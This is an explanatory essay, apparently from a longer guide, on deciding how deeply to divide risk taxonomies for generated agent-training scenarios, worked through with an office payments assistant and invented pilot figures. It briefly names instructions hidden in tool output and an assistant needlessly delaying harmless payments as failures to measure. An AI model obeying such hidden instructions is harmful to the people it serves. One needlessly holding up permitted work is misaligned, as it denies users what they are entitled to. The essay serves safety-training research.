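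People may also disagree about values. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, people agreed barely more than chance would predict about pity (kappa 0.09) and agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. A developer who stopped dividing wherever people disagreed would leave pity as a single category, although a model may need more guidance on pity than on physical harm.

A builder can also aim for a total number of categories. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), which tests agents that look after computer clusters, sorts the causes of faults into about 24 categories. The reasoning was that with 60 or more, several categories would often fit the same fault, and with ten or fewer, different faults would share a category. There is no reason to expect 24 to suit payments too.

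People who build a taxonomy from real cases can stop dividing when new cases add no categories. *VisTaxa* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted 400 historical charts in batches of 100, under a rule that the taxonomy is finished once a new batch adds no categories. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026) similarly requires a final round in which nobody adds, merges or splits categories. This kind of rule is risky for generated scenarios, because a model that keeps writing about phishing will add no new categories even if the taxonomy is incomplete.

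The rule that best fits training is to divide a risk only where its parts call for different remedies. It comes from *Measuring What Matters* (2025) by Goh, Khoo and colleagues, who test chatbots for Singapore's government technology agency. For example, they divide hateful content by severity because a user might get a warning for a discriminatory remark but a ban for outright hate speech.

### Five tests for each branch: a proposal

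Dividing one branch can be useful even when dividing its neighbour would waste examples, so a developer should test each branch separately. Researchers have used versions of the five tests proposed here, but nobody seems to have applied them together to scenarios for agents. The test that needs the fewest resources comes first, so that a poor division fails early.

**Does the right action differ?** For each proposed child, the developer writes one line stating what the agent must check and what it should do next. Children with the same line should merge. Seo and colleagues applied this reasoning to nine kinds of hate speech, all of which their medical chatbot would block. Children that lead to the same action are still separate lessons if the agent must check different things. The office assistant should ask the manager both when the amount has changed and when the approval belongs to another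 supplier, but it discovers the first problem by comparing totals and the second by comparing names.

**Can a blind classifier tell the children apart?** The developer generates perhaps 40 scenarios for each child category and removes the category names. A model that did not write the scenarios then sorts them into the categories using only the definitions. With four children, guessing gets 25% right, and accuracy near that level means the scenarios don't reflect the distinctions or the definitions are unclear. Scenarios for all the children should use the same suppliers, amounts and tools. Otherwise the classifier may rely on an incidental detail, such as caterers always appearing in one child's scenarios.

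High accuracy alone does not justify a division, because a classifier can perfectly separate scenarios about caterers from scenarios about printers even if both pose the same risk. The developer should also have the classifier sort scenarios written from the undivided parent. If these already spread evenly over the proposed children, dividing the parent will add little.

**Does each child category have enough scenarios after filtering?** The developer counts the scenarios that remain after quality checks and the removal of duplicates, then compares the count with the number the training budget requires. Davidson and colleagues' results showed that pass rates for one subject are a poor guide to those for another. If a category falls short because the simulated office lacks something it needs, such as delivery records, the developer can add it. If the failure can happen in only a few ways,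 the developer should merge the category with a neighbouring one unless the failure is severe.

**Can labellers agree?** Agreement matters only if people will have to assign scenarios to leaves, since a generated scenario is already labelled with the leaf it was generated from. The developer should calculate kappa within the branch, because an average over the whole tree can hide low agreement on a category such as pity. If kappa stays low after the definitions are rewritten, the developer can still use the children to guide generation and report results for the parent.

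**Do results improve on held-out tests?** Training on the divided branch should reduce failures on scenarios that the developer kept out of training, without making the agent refuse or delay more harmless tasks. This test takes the most resources, and it is the only one that measures the agent's conduct. A division can pass the other four tests and fail this one if the agent already generalises well from the parent's scenarios.

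### Three statistical tools

Statisticians and psychologists developed three formulas that can help with these tests. Using them on risk taxonomies is again a proposal.

Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone introduced cost-complexity pruning in *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984). The method grows a decision tree too large, then cuts branches to minimise

R(T) + α|T|

where R(T) is the error of the tree T, |T| is its number of leaves and α is the price of a leaf. For one category, let R₁ be the error if it stays a single leaf and R_k the error if it has k leaves. Dividing it is worthwhile if

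(R₁ − R_k)/(k − 1) > α

For a risk taxonomy, R could be the number of failures on held-out tests, weighted by severity, and α would be the smallest reduction in failures that justifies writing and maintaining another leaf.

The method assumes that dividing one branch does not change the error in another. That is true of a decision tree, where each case ends up in one leaf, but an agent may apply what it learns in one branch to another. R is also much harder to measure for a risk taxonomy, because each version needs new training runs, while software can prune and rescore a decision tree in seconds. A developer can therefore compare only a few candidate divisions.

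The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is

f₁/n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a developer writes 75 scenarios from "an approval that does not cover this payment" and groups them by what the assistant must check. In this invented example, 58 involve an approval already used for an earlier bill and 15 an approval for a different supplier. One involves a changed amount, and one an approval whose condition nobody has met. The estimate is 2/75, or about 3%.

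At 3%, more scenarios from the same prompt would rarely add a new kind. A high figure would be a reason to generate more before dividing the leaf. But the estimate doesn't measure how evenly the scenarios are spread across kinds. The changed amount appears in only one of 75 scenarios, and dividing the leaf would make it more common even if it added no new kinds.

The estimate assumes independent draws from one unchanging source, so it fails if the generating model sees its earlier scenarios. It also describes only what that model tends to write, so the 3% does not mean that the scenarios cover 97% of the ways an approval can fail to match a payment in a real office. To estimate that coverage, the developer would need to apply the formula to a sample of real incidents.

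Gluck and Corter (1985) proposed category utility to help explain why people favour categories of middling breadth, such as "dog" over "animal" or "spaniel". It measures how much knowing an object's category improves guesses about its features. Fisher (1987) used a version for automatic clustering that divides by the number of categories, K:

CU = (1/K) Σₖ P(Cₖ) [Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = vᵢⱼ | Cₖ)² − Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = vᵢⱼ)²]

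Here Cₖ is a category, Aᵢ is a feature and vᵢⱼ is one of that feature's values. For example, the only feature might be what the assistant must check, with four equally common values. Two children that each mix two of the values score 0.13, and four children with one value each score 0.19. Dividing those four again by type of supplier gives eight children and lowers the score to 0.09, because the type of supplier does not help predict what the assistant must check.

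Category utility gives every listed feature equal weight, so it is reliable only if the developer has listed the right ones. If the list also includes two details that depend only on the supplier, such as the service and the layout of the bill, the eight children score 0.22, which is higher than the score for the four. For a risk taxonomy, the list should therefore contain only features that affect what the agent ought to do.

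Measures based on the meaning of whole texts have the same weakness. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a test of safety in everyday advice, uses ten categories because that number best separated clusters of user queries. This method is reasonable for sorting questions by subject, but not for separating the caterer's £900 and £960 bills.

### Uneven depth and variety within a leaf

Dividing a branch further is more worthwhile if its failures are severe, because preventing each one matters more. If emptying the company's account counts as 50 times worse than a late fee, preventing it once justifies as many extra leaves as preventing 50 late fees. A broad prompt is also likely to miss rare, severe cases.

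Poor transfer between a category's children is another reason to divide it further. A developer can check for it by leaving one child out of training and testing the agent on it. If the agent does almost as well as when it trained on that child, the child does not need its own leaf. Instructions hidden in tool output are a good candidate for finer division, since fine-tuning made failures on them more common in Loye and colleagues' experiments.

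Some existing risk taxonomies are uneven. Goh and colleagues divide only some of their risks by severity. *Opir* has the same depth everywhere, but it has 67 leaves under weapons of mass destruction and 30 under violence and physical harm.

Details that don't change the right action should be chosen at random for each scenario rather than added as new levels. Suppose the developer wants three accounting tools, four tones of message and three types of supplier. Adding these as levels would turn every leaf into 36. If each scenario instead draws one tool, one tone and one supplier type at random, a leaf with 19 scenarios still includes each tool about six times and each tone about five times. Kutasov and colleagues' results with varied tools and system prompts support this approach.

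A detail should become a leaf if the agent's failure rate depends on it. If the agent notices a changed amount in an email but misses it in a spreadsheet, its training is not carrying over to spreadsheets, and they need their own quota of scenarios. A developer who later divides a category should keep the old one in the records as the parent. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* recommends keeping all existing category names so that earlier scores remain comparable.

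### A matched-budget pilot: a proposal

A developer can run a pilot to test whether depth helps before paying for a full dataset. For the office assistant, the developer could train separate versions on one, two and three levels of division of "financial harm". Each version would get 900 examples after filtering, 300 for each of the three first-level branches, and half of the 900 would be harmless counterparts. Fixing the number per branch keeps a finely divided branch from taking examples from the others. If each division after the first produces four children, a leaf has 300, 75 or about 19 examples, depending on the version.

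All versions use the same generating model, filters, trajectory-writing model and training method. A fourth version should have only one division but draw tools, wording and settings at random. If it performs as well as the version with three divisions, the developer can get the same benefit without the extra levels.

Five random seeds per version may be enough for a pilot, which makes 20 runs for four versions. Each seed should have newly generated scenarios, because chance affects the data as well as the training. The developer should treat each run as one observation, even if it yields 1,000 test results, because the same chance effects influence all the results from one trained copy.

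The remaining first-level branch, "Failing to pay on time", stays out of training in every version. *ProGuard* (2025), which trains guard models, uses held-out categories differently. It removes half of a taxonomy's categories at random and tests whether models recognise unsafe content that fits none of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini tended to force such content into the remaining categories. An agent needs to be tested on whether it notices an unfamiliar problem at all.

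The test set must be independent of the tree that produced the training data. Otherwise the model trained on the deepest version of the tree will already have been trained on the test's categories. Office staff who have never seen the tree could write scenarios from experience, and a different model could write variants of them.

The test could have 1,000 risky scenarios, with 200 for each trained branch, 200 about late payments and 200 about problems that the tree omits, such as forgotten customer bills. A separate set of 1,000 harmless tasks would measure over-refusal, including whether the assistant needlessly delays payments. Testing 20 copies on all 2,000 would produce 40,000 trajectories, so a model would have to score them while people check a sample.

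With 1,000 risky scenarios, the pilot has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 15%, if results hardly differ between runs of the same version. The developer should decide in advance how large an improvement would justify another level. If failures fall but the assistant delays many more harmless payments, the next step is probably to add harmless counterparts rather than leaves.

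### Two branches of the office assistant's tree

Suppose the developer is considering two divisions. The leaf "an approval that does not cover this payment" could have four children:

- The amount changed after approval.
- The approval was for a different supplier.
- An earlier bill already used up the approval.
- The approval had a condition that nobody has met, such as "pay once the chairs arrive".

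"Paying a fraudster" could also have four subcategories, one each for fraudsters posing as a supplier, the landlord, a courier and the tax office.

All the figures in the table are invented for illustration. The last two rows are averages over five runs of the pilot. They compare two divisions with three for the approval leaf, and one division with two for the fraudster leaf.

| Test | Approval that does not cover this payment | Paying a fraudster |
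|---|---|---|
| Different things to check | 4 | 1 |
| Blind classifier's accuracy | 84% | 97% |
| Usable scenarios per 100 written, for each child | 52, 47, 41 and 16 | 66, 63, 70 and 61 |
| Labellers' kappa | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Failures in 200 risky tests, undivided and divided | 48 and 30 | 16 and 15 |
| Harmless payments held up out of 200, undivided and divided | 12 and 13 | 10 and 18 |

The fraudster category's subcategories are easier to classify, fill and label, but the assistant should respond to all four in the same way, by confirming the demand through a contact already on file. Dividing the leaf prevented only one failure in 200. The assistant also held up eight more harmless payments. That increase could be due to chance, but the division brought almost no benefit to offset it.

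The approval leaf scores worse on the tests that take less work. Unmet conditions produced only 16 usable scenarios per 100, because many of the simulated offices had no delivery records. The budget calls for about 19, so the developer adds the records and writes more scenarios. Even with rewritten definitions, labellers often disagreed about whether a larger second bill was a new bill or a changed one. The developer therefore keeps the four children for generating scenarios but reports results for the parent.

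Suppose the developer has set α at two failures per extra leaf. Dividing the approval leaf prevents (48 − 30)/3 = 6 failures per extra leaf, which is well above α. Dividing the fraudster leaf prevents (16 − 15)/3 = 0.33, or 1.7 if a payment to a fraudster counts five times as heavily, and both values are below α.

The failure rate on approval scenarios fell by nine percentage points, but with 200 tests the margin of error is about eight points, so the true drop could be as small as one point. A drop that small would not justify the division, so the developer should repeat the comparison with more approval scenarios before building a large dataset on it.

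For now, the developer divides the approval leaf into four, merges the fraudster subcategories back into one leaf, and picks the fraudster's disguise at random for each scenario.
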